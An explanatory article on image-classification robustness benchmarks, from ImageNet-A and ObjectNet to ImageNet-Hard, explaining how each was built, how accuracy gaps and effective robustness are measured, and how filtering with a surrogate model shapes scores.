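# Image recognition benchmarks built after 2022 to challenge foundation vision models

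## Why the earlier robustness benchmarks stopped being hard

An image recognition benchmark is a fixed set of labelled pictures that researchers use to measure how often a computer program names the right object. The usual benchmark is ImageNet. According to OpenAI's web page announcing its CLIP model, more than 25,000 workers sorted ImageNet's 14 million images into 22,000 categories. Most research uses a smaller version with 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and a validation set of 50,000 images for testing. The categories range from bananas and school buses to pairs that few people could tell apart, such as the Norwich terrier and the Norfolk terrier. A classifier gives every category a score for each picture, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring category matches the label.

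ImageNet accuracy rose so far during the 2010s that some researchers called the best classifiers superhuman. But ImageNet's training and test images were collected the same way, so a high score may not carry over to images collected differently. Researchers call a difference between the images a model is trained on and those it is tested on a distribution shift. In 2019 and 2020, several groups built test sets that introduced such a shift while keeping some or all of ImageNet's categories. Five became standard: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

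Classifiers trained on ImageNet did badly on most of the five earlier robustness benchmarks and failed almost completely on one. Foundation vision models, which developers pretrain on large, broad image or image-text data for use in many tasks, now score above 90% on two of the five.

### How the five sets were built

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these benchmarks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could, to learn whether years of tuning against one validation set had inflated the scores. Their 10,000 or so images come from Flickr and date from the same period as ImageNet's own, according to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but this is poor evidence of overfitting, because the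 ranking of models hardly changed and each point gained on the old set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. Engstrom and colleagues later traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected, and put the corrected figure at 3.6 points.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. It contains 7,500 photographs chosen because ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified them. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes, ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, and discarded any that either version classified correctly in any of ten crops or gave more than 15% confidence for the right class. They then limited how often the same confusion could recur, and graduate students picked clear, single-object images from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter,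 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and the students kept 80.

ImageNet-A excludes images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, in order to remove those a model can solve with a shortcut, such as guessing "cow" from green pasture. ResNet-50 therefore scores low by design, but networks not used in the filtering also failed. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on normal pictures of the same classes.

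ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test for a different shortcut, recognising objects by texture and colour more than by shape. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, about 50,000 sketch-like images covering all 1,000 classes, to test a training method meant to reduce this reliance. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, 30,000 "renditions" of 200 classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and origami. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings, so its training set contained very few. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 92% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from those 200 classes but only 36% of the renditions.

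ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap because ImageNet-R includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. When adding them, Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, pitch-black images and the entire "pirate ship" class, which the original collectors had gathered incorrectly.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet, by Andrei Barbu and colleagues, as a set of 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took to order, with controls over background, rotation and viewpoint. These are nuisance factors, meaning properties of an image that can change without changing the correct label. People tend to photograph a chair upright, in a room, from the front, and ObjectNet was meant to include less typical photographs. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet, so ImageNet models can be tested on 18,574 of its images. *Complementary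 datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that leading classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on these images than on ImageNet. ObjectNet's licence forbids fine-tuning on it.

It is debatable how much of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet came from odd poses. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ObjectNet scenes often contain several objects, while ImageNet pictures tend to show one, so a classifier may be naming an object other than the target. The paper therefore draws boxes around the target objects and tests models on the cropped contents.

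At first, ImageNet-A scores seemed hard to raise. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ten times as much labelled data raised its score from 2.2% to 11.4%. Fine-tuning it on four fifths of ImageNet-A left it below 2% on the remaining fifth. Newer architectures helped more, and the best one Hendrycks and colleagues tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached 28.2%.

### How CLIP classifies images

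The large jump came with CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each image, the task was to pick the text that had accompanied it from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. Training pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes the others apart.

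Zero-shot classification chooses among class names by matching an image to text, with no training on the benchmark's own labelled images. A researcher writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text network g turns each sentence into a vector, and the image network f does the same for the image. The prediction for an image x is the category c whose sentence t(c) gives the highest cosine similarity between f(x) and g(t(c)).

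The wording of the prompt matters, and OpenAI acknowledged that finding a good one can take trial and error. Researchers also adapt the prompt to the test set. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a sketch of a" followed by the class name for ImageNet-Sketch, and its prompt for ImageNet-R mentions an artistic rendering. A zero-shot model can therefore get a hint about the distribution shift that a ResNet never gets. A model can also be called zero-shot regardless of what its pretraining data contained, and a web-scale collection may include a great many sketches.

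### The scores, old and new

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The ResNet-101 figures come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). The CLIP figures are for its largest version and come from OpenAI's paper. The newest zero-shot figures come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and are for a CLIP-style model from Meta with a 1.9-billion-parameter image network.

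The ViT-22B column, from *DINOv3* (2025), shows results from a different method, linear probing. Google pretrained the 22-billion-parameter network on 3 to 4 billion labelled images. Researchers then froze it and trained a single linear layer on ImageNet's labels.

| Test set | Images | Classes | ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | ViT-22B, linear probe on ImageNet | CLIP (2021), zero-shot | Perception Encoder (2025), zero-shot |
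|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,000 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 65.6 | 83.2 | 70.1 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | 27.6 | – | 60.2 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 39.8 | 94.3 | 88.9 | 96.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 4.5 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| ObjectNet (overlap) | 18,574 | 113 | 36.6 | 74.3 | 72.3 | 88.2 |

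In the clearest comparison, ResNet-101 and CLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet but differ by more than 70 percentage points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet accuracy was not a good proxy for what the five sets measured.

Training on ImageNet's labels also helps less on robustness benchmarks than on ImageNet itself. When OpenAI fitted a linear classifier on CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but the average over seven robustness datasets did not improve. The results for ViT-22B are similar. LiT-22B, a zero-shot version that pairs it with a text network, scores 3.6 points lower than the linear probe on ImageNet but 6.3 points higher on ImageNet-A and 13.3 points higher on ObjectNet. Some of these gains may come from the evaluation protocol, since evaluators differ in how many wrong answers they include among the options. Perception Encoder's accuracy on ObjectNet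 drops from 88.2% to 79.0% when it has to choose among all 313 classes instead of 113.

Models can also score well without training on captions. DINOv3, a Meta model that learns from images without labels or text, comes close behind Perception Encoder on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet when both are tested with a linear probe. In the same comparison, Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2, another image-text model, now beat ViT-22B on both datasets.

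The five sets did not all become easier for the same reason. A small CLIP-style model trained on 413 million web pairs scores 73.5% on ImageNet-R, nearly double the ResNet's score, but only 21.6% on ImageNet-A. Web data alone seems to have solved most of the renditions problem, which is unsurprising given how many cartoons and toys the web contains. ImageNet-A also required bigger models and better training. Perception Encoder's small, middle and large versions score 62.4%, 89.0% and 92.6% on it, although the larger versions also use higher-resolution images.

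Bolya and colleagues tuned their training recipe on a fixed collection of 2.3 billion image-text pairs, so some of the improvement came from the training method rather than from more data. Raising the final image resolution added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on the average of six test sets, the five above plus ImageNet. Heavier cropping, colour changes and flipping during training added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

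### What a near-ceiling score hides

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%, based on their own graduate students. Perception Encoder scores higher than that, and about as high as an ordinary classifier does on easy pictures of the same 200 classes, so the difficulty added by the ResNet-50 filter is mostly gone.

ImageNet-R is the clearest case of saturation, the state in which leading models score so close to the highest attainable score that a benchmark no longer separates them. That maximum is below 100% because some labels are wrong or ambiguous. In Bolya and colleagues' comparison, SigLIP 2 scores 96.6%, while Perception Encoder and CoCa, a Google model from 2022, both score 96.5%. With 30,000 images, chance in which images were included can shift a score by about 0.1 points either way, so these three are tied. Model size also makes little difference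 on ImageNet-R. The original SigLIP, with 0.3 billion parameters in its image network, scores 95.0%, and EVA-CLIP-18B, which is nearly sixty times larger, scores 95.7%, although the two are more than ten points apart on ImageNet-A.

Averages make this harder to notice. Perception Encoder leads SigLIP 2 by 86.6 to 86.2 on the six-set average that Bolya and colleagues use as their headline robustness figure. It is slightly ahead on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet and slightly behind on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and those five differences cancel out. The whole lead comes from 2.1 points on ImageNet-A, or about 160 photographs. That difference is probably real, since it is several times what chance would produce, but it is weak evidence that one model is more robust than the other.

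ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch look different because no model is near 100% on either, and scores have stalled. In 2022, CoCa scored 80.7% on ImageNet-V2 and 77.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, slightly higher than Perception Encoder three years later. Both sets use all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the terrier breeds, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use 200 classes deliberately chosen to be hard to mix up. This is why a model can score higher on "adversarial" photographs than on ImageNet itself, and why comparing rows of the table is a poor way to judge which shift is hardest. ImageNet-Sketch also has the defects that Hendrycks and colleagues found when they borrowed from it. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the plateau at 77% reflects a lasting weakness with drawings or whether much of the remaining error comes from bad labels and near-identical breeds.

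The remaining errors are also too few to show much about why models fail. At 92.6%, Perception Encoder gets about 555 ImageNet-A images wrong, fewer than three per class. Those images differ from normal ones in some combination of lighting, pose, background, clutter and framing, and nobody recorded which factors changed in each image. Hendrycks and colleagues criticized existing robustness sets in 2020 for changing several factors together in unspecified ways. This mattered less when models failed on 95% of the images, because any improvement was visible. With so few errors left, researchers cannot use ImageNet-A to tell whether a model still has trouble with, for example, upside-down objects.

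Image benchmarks built after 2022 to challenge models that do well on the older ones fall into three broad groups. Some merge existing datasets and keep the images that strong models still get wrong. Others contain images that researchers made or edited with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, usually guided by a text description. The rest control a single factor, such as viewpoint or occlusion, so that researchers can identify the cause of a drop in accuracy.

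## What it means for a benchmark to recover an accuracy gap

Papers that introduce a new benchmark usually report an accuracy gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on the new images and some reference. Researchers use at least four references, and a model can have a large gap relative to one and no gap relative to another. In the formulas below, acc(f, S) is the accuracy of model f on test set S.

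| Quantity | Formula | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from ImageNet | acc(f, ImageNet) − acc(f, new) | The same model on ImageNet |
| Matched drop | acc(f, easy) − acc(f, hard) | The same model on easier versions of the same images |
| Shortfall from people | acc(people, new) − acc(f, new) | People on the same images |
| Effective robustness | acc(f, new) − β(acc(f, ImageNet)) | The accuracy β that ordinary models' results predict |

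A high number is bad for the model in the first three rows and good in the last.

### Drops and shortfalls

The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to another image set, such as ObjectNet, is the easiest gap to compute but the hardest to interpret. The two sets can differ in their classes, their label quality, the number of objects per picture and how collectors chose the pictures, and the drop combines the effects of all these differences. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) dealt with the difference in classes by scoring models only on the ImageNet classes that also occur in the new set, but this leaves the other differences in place.

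A drop in accuracy is easier to interpret when the hard images have matching easy ones. Waterbirds, for example, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. The birds are the same, so the background is very likely responsible for the 18-point drop.

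Real photographs are harder to match on everything except the background. CounterAnimal, described in *SwordBench* (2026), splits photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those with a common background and those with an uncommon one, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models consistently score more than 5 points lower on the uncommon backgrounds. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that masking out the background with a method called OCCAM hardly changed the gap for some models, including two with gaps of about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar classes. Viewpoint may differ between the two groups because photographers probably stand in different places when a polar bear is on grass than when it is on ice.

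How far a model falls short of human accuracy depends on which people it is compared with. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five of its authors trained themselves on ImageNet's categories and then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2. An answer counted as correct if it named anything in the picture that reviewers had accepted as a valid label. On ImageNet the five scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, so a model at 95% would beat the least accurate of them but not the most accurate.

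Each person's accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 differed by less than a point, while the three models in the same comparison lost 5.3 to 8.4 points on ImageNet-V2. One of those models, which had trained on a billion Instagram images, outscored two of the five people on ImageNet but none of them on ImageNet-V2. Since people did about equally well on both sets, unrecognisable images are unlikely to explain the models' drop.

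### Effective robustness

The raw drop in accuracy can also mislead when researchers compare models. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted images but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5. To decide which is more robust, researchers need to know what shifted accuracy to expect at each level of standard accuracy.

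Taori and colleagues estimated this from 78 models trained on ImageNet with no special robustness technique. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet, using a logit scale, the models fell almost exactly on a line. The baseline is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and w and b come from fitting the line. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Effective robustness is the model's height above the line:

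ρ(f) = acc(f, new) − β(acc(f, ImageNet))

Suppose the line predicts 70% for the first model in the example and 82% for the second. Then ρ is +5 points for the first and −6 for the second.

A technique with a high ρ is not necessarily useful, because it might lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in a given model's shifted accuracy when a technique is applied. On a test of small changes between video frames, models trained to resist adversarial perturbations were on average 6.7 points above the line, but such training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

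CLIP seemed to break the pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found two CLIP models well above the line on all the natural shifts it plotted. But CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy is not really an in-distribution score (a score on images like those it trained on). For *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images. Each group looked more robust with the other group's data as the reference because its low score on that data lowered its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

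Their revision predicts shifted accuracy from both in-distribution scores, x and y:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

CLIP models trained on 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, a web collection, had an average effective robustness of about 6 points over four shifted sets when ImageNet was the only reference, and zero when both references were used. Using both also made the prediction much better. On ImageNet-R, the fit explained 98% of the variation, up from 22%.

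The CLIP models do recognise more drawings than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that these higher scores are roughly what one would expect from the models' accuracy on data like their training data. This relationship does not hold for every model. A larger model that they downloaded and had not used in the fit scored 7.5 points above the prediction on ImageNet-R. The method also requires knowing what each model trained on, which many developers keep private.

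### From a low score to a lack of robustness

Whichever gap a paper reports, the usual conclusion is that current models are not robust. Getting there from "models score low on this set" takes four premises:

1. The labels are right.
2. People can do the task.
3. The low score is not a product of how the builders selected the images.
4. The images represent something that models will meet in use.

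Correct labels do not guarantee that people can do the task. A photograph of a spatula in a dark drawer may be labeled correctly even though nobody could tell what it shows. Detecting this problem requires testing people on the images. A review of the labels is needed to catch other errors, such as a sharp photograph of a spatula labeled "ladle". *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* includes a small test with people on CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark that the paper also rebuilds. On the hardest images of the old and new versions, people's average accuracy differed by only 0.8 points, so the new images were probably not harder for humans.

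The premise about use is mostly a matter of judgement. Rare images can matter if mistakes on them have serious consequences, so unusual scenes alone are not a reason to dismiss a benchmark. But there is evidence that a model robust to one kind of change is not necessarily robust to another. In Taori and colleagues' tests, effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, and for adversarial perturbations the correlation was about zero. A model's score on manipulated images may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour on ordinary photographs from a new source.

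Selection needs the most explanation, because it can produce a very low score even when the other three premises hold.

### A worked example of selection

In a hypothetical example, two models, A and B, each have 80% accuracy on a pool of 1,000 correctly labelled images. A benchmark builder uses A as a surrogate model, meaning a model whose mistakes are used to choose which images enter the benchmark. B also fails on 60% of the images that A gets wrong.

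| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The builder keeps the 200 images in the bottom row. A now scores 0% by construction. B scores 80 out of 200, or 40%, which is half its accuracy on the pool. The photographs come from the same source, and neither model has changed. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that anyone can give an imperfect model a test that consists entirely of its errors.

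The selection effect is the part of a benchmark's difficulty that comes from keeping images that some model got wrong. For B it is

P(B wrong | A wrong) − P(B wrong) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

If the two models made their mistakes independently, B would score 80% on the kept images, as it does on the pool. B's score falls only because its errors overlap with A's.

Real models share more of their errors than the models in the invented example. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong. This happened on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if errors were independent. Two models with the group's average accuracy of 75.6% and this level of agreement would share about 69% of their errors, so each would score only about 31% on the images the other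 got wrong.

Selection also exaggerates progress. Suppose a newer model, C, gets 90% of the pool right, and 70 of its 100 errors are among the 200 kept images. C then scores 65% on the benchmark, so its 10-point advantage over B on the pool becomes a 25-point advantage. Taori and colleagues found a much steeper effect on ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50, the surrogate, scored close to chance. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Because of this bend, effective robustness, which assumes a single line, does not work well for filtered sets, so Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out.

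The benchmark can also distort the ranking of models. C's other 30 errors are on images that A got right, so the benchmark omits them. A model D that is as accurate as B on the pool (80%), but makes its mistakes independently of A, would score 80% on the benchmark, while B would score 40%. Bowman and Dahl warn that selecting images this way rewards developers for making models that are different without being better.

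In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of filtering model affects a benchmark's results. They filtered four text datasets with each of 18 language models in turn and evaluated all 18 on the remaining examples. Stronger filtering models generally produced sets that were harder for all the models, but the ranking changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model ranked lower on sets it had filtered itself. These results are from text, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of data. It applies directly to ImageNet-Hard, whose builders kept images that one CLIP model still misclassified after 324 attempts at zooming, so that model's low score on the benchmark is a result of how the images were selected.

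### What a selected set can still show

B's score of 40% is still informative. If A's failures were accidents of its training, B would miss about 20% of these images, but it misses 60%. Something about the images makes both models fail, and identifying it could be more useful than measuring average accuracy on easy images again.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives a reason to expect such shared failures. For every pair of models among the same 66 classifiers, the less accurate model was right where the more accurate one was wrong on less than 9% of ImageNet images. For about three quarters of the pairs, the figure was less than 5%. Weaker models therefore tend to misclassify the images that stronger models misclassify. Some evidence suggests that models' errors will not diverge as the models improve, though it comes from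 language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than expected by chance, and more so when both are accurate.

A measure called error consistency puts a number on the overlap. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses it to compare models with people, gives the formula

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

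where p_o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. For A and B, p_o is 0.84 and p_e is 0.68, so κ is 0.5. Zero would mean no more overlap than chance. On LAION-C's images, people and models made different mistakes. Images that many models miss and most people get right are much better evidence of a weakness in the models than images that everyone misses.

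Wrong labels can also produce shared failures. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 images in the pool had wrong labels and both models correctly recognised the objects in them. Both models would be marked wrong on all 20 images, which would then enter the benchmark. The rate of wrong labels would rise from 2% to 10%, and the label ceiling, the highest score a perfect recogniser could expect, would fall to 90%. Phang and colleagues saw something similar in two of their datasets, where filtering favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, and stronger filters favoured them more. Builders therefore need to check labels after selecting images, even if they have already checked the whole pool.

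### An unselected sample as a control

To separate selection from distribution shift, researchers can test models on a random sample of the pool, taken before any model filters it. The drop from ImageNet then splits into two parts:

acc(f, ImageNet) − acc(f, selected) = [acc(f, ImageNet) − acc(f, pool)] + [acc(f, pool) − acc(f, selected)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the image source, and the second is the effect of selection. If B scored 85% on ImageNet, its total drop would be 45 points, 5 from the new source and 40 from selection. The random sample should go through the same human checks as the final benchmark, or the second bracket will also include the effect of removing bad images.

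*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which builds its benchmark from diffusion-generated images, reports that a large CLIP model scored 94% to 96% on the generated images before selection, compared with 75% on ImageNet. For that model, the generated images were easier than ImageNet, and the final set was difficult because it kept images that models had misclassified.

Selecting images can create an accuracy gap even without a surrogate model. ImageNet-V2 was meant to match ImageNet on how often crowd workers accepted an image's label, but this rate was estimated from only about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that always land heads. The kept coins look rigged until someone flips them again. When Engstrom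 and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. This mismatch accounts for most of the models' drop in accuracy. It is compatible with Shankar and colleagues' finding that people do equally well on both sets, because someone who has studied all 1,000 categories may recognise an image that a crowd worker would reject.

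## Collections merged from the images that models still get wrong

Researchers at the University of Alberta, Auburn University and Ubisoft built ImageNet-Hard, released in 2023, from images in seven existing sets that a large CLIP model misclassified under every framing they tried. The sets were ImageNet, the five earlier robustness benchmarks and ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, blur or weather effects. They kept 10,980 images after cleaning, and most of the models they tested scored below 20% on them.

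### The zoom study

The benchmark grew out of a study of how framing affects classifiers. Standard preprocessing shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224-by-224 square. This can cut off objects near the edge, and it leaves small objects small. The builders suspected that much of the progress in image classification since 2012 had come from networks getting better at finding the right region, more than from getting better at describing what is in it.

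To test this, they ran six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to CLIP, on 324 versions of every image. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each size they divided it into a three-by-three grid and cut out a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, padding with black where the picture was too small. An image counted as classifiable if the network got it right in at least one of the 324 crops. The table gives some of the top-1 accuracies from *ImageNet-Hard*, in per cent.

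| Test set | ResNet-50, standard crop | ResNet-50, best of 324 | CLIP, standard crop | CLIP, best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 96.8 | 75.0 | 96.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.2 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 | 68.8 | 87.7 | 99.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.9 | 47.6 | 58.2 | 89.0 |
| ObjectNet (overlap) | 36.2 | 76.8 | 66.3 | 93.1 |

With the best crop, CLIP correctly classifies about 10,900 more images on ImageNet, 2,000 more on ImageNet-A, 3,400 more on ImageNet-R, 15,700 more on ImageNet-Sketch and 5,000 more on ObjectNet. Even AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet rises from 56% to 90%.

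These best-crop figures are upper bounds that no classifier could achieve in practice, because picking the successful crop requires knowing the right answer. An image counts as correct even if the other 323 crops all produced wrong answers. Some of the successes are also luck. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right at least once in 324 tries about 28% of the time, and among ImageNet-A's 200 classes about 80% of the time. ResNet-50's 66.7% on ImageNet-A is therefore worse than random guessing, probably because it repeats the same wrong answers across crops.

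Luck cannot explain most of the gain on ImageNet, though. The builders repeated the exercise with only the 36 most useful crops for each network and dataset. This lowers chance accuracy on ImageNet to 3.6%, yet AlexNet still reached 85%. They also needed the labels to choose those crops.

They also tried combining a network's predictions over many crops, to benefit from zooming without using the labels. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, averaging over zoomed-in crops raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 79.3%, far short of its best-crop figure of 97.2%. On ImageNet-A, taking the most confident prediction raised the same model's accuracy from 9.6% to 24.7%, against a best-crop figure of 78.0%. CLIP benefited less. None of the combinations got it above 77.0% on ImageNet, and zooming in lowered its accuracy on ObjectNet by at least 6 points.

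The study suggests that framing accounts for some of the difficulty of ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. On these two sets, ResNet-50's best-crop accuracy was 23 to 25 points higher with crops from the centre of the picture than with crops from the worst position, compared with 1 to 5 points higher on the other sets. Enlarging ImageNet-A pictures and keeping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from about zero to 14.6%. Almost any change to ImageNet-A pictures would help ResNet-50, because the set consists of images it got wrong, but ImageNet-trained networks not used in the filtering improved too. An object detector also found more objects per picture in both sets than in ImageNet. A model can therefore raise its score on either set by handling clutter better, without getting better at recognising odd poses.

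### How the builders assembled the benchmark

ImageNet-Hard was meant to remove framing as an excuse. The builders went through five steps:

1. They ran CLIP on all 324 crops of every image in six of the sets and kept an image only if every crop gave a wrong answer. For ImageNet photographs, they accepted either the original label or any label from ImageNet-ReaL, a later relabelling.
2. They repeated this for ImageNet-C. The original ImageNet-C images are already cropped, sometimes with the main object missing, so the builders applied the corruptions again to the full photographs. Of 19 corruptions they used six that gave CLIP low accuracy: impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness and zoom blur. The total was now 13,925 images.
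3. They looked through the whole collection and removed 295 unusable images, such as an entirely black "sketch" labelled "great white shark".
4. One of them flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels. Three students judged all of these, and another 38 students judged 50 each. An image stayed if all three students in the first group accepted its label, or if two did and everyone in the second group who saw it agreed. This removed 2,280 images.
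5. They removed 370 images from eight classes that are hard to tell apart by definition, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980.

The *ImageNet-Hard* project page describes the dataset before the last step of its construction, when it had 11,350 images. This is why the higher-resolution version of CLIP has two reported scores, 2.30% on the older dataset and 2.02% on the final one.

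The students checked the labels of fewer than 10% of the final images, because the first reader had not flagged the rest.

About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, matched 5,646 of its images to ImageNet validation photographs by comparing thumbnails, and classed 4,551 as unchanged copies and 1,095 as corrupted versions. The count of unchanged copies is probably much too high. CLIP's best-crop accuracy on ImageNet was 98.8% when the ReaL labels also counted, so only about 600 unaltered photographs could have passed the filter. Brightening a picture or adding fine noise hardly changes a 32-by-32 thumbnail, so most of the 4,551 are probably corrupted versions from ImageNet-C too. A photograph can appear up to seven times, once unaltered and once with each corruption, so the benchmark contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

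Most of the other half comes from ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, with smaller contributions from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

### Scores on the original and 4K versions

The next table gives top-1 accuracy (%) for eight of the twelve models in the builders' main comparison. Input images are 224 by 224 pixels unless the table gives another size.

| Model | ImageNet-Hard | ImageNet-Hard-4K |
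|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (the surrogate model) | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| AlexNet | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG-14 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7, 600 pixels | 23.2 | 18.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 800 pixels | 39.0 | 28.4 |

The order of the models is mostly a selection effect. AlexNet is 19 points behind CLIP on ImageNet but ahead of it here. The effect also affects models similar to CLIP. The builders tested 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-style models on other web data, and none scored as high as 16%. On ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 was the surrogate, the order is reversed.

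The builders noticed that models with larger input images tended to do better. Resolution may be part of the reason, but EfficientNet-L2 is also much larger than the other networks in its family and was trained on a large extra set of unlabelled images.

The builders made the 4K version to test whether sharper pictures would help. They enlarged every image with GigaGAN, a network that generates images and can fill in plausible detail. All twelve models they compared did slightly or much worse on the enlarged images. Most of these models shrink the picture again before classifying it, so their scores are little evidence about whether sharpness helps. EfficientNet-L2 can use more of the added detail, and it lost more than 10 points. But GigaGAN invents that detail, so photographs taken at a higher resolution might still be easier.

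Scores have since risen a lot. The best of 103 classifiers that Guo tested in 2026 reached 62.5% on the ImageNet half of the benchmark, though this is not directly comparable with EfficientNet-L2's 39.0% on the full set.

### Hard to recognise or wrongly labelled

The builders described the leftover images in two ways. The first concerns the 0.39% of ImageNet photographs, about 200, that none of the five ImageNet-trained networks classified correctly in any crop. They sorted these into four kinds:

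- pictures with too little information, because they are dark, blurred, noisy or partly hidden
- objects in a rare form, pose or style
- illusions, such as a shadow that looks like a staircase
- scenes with several objects, only some of which are among the accepted labels

The last kind is a problem with the labels, since a network that names one of the unlisted objects has recognised something in the image.

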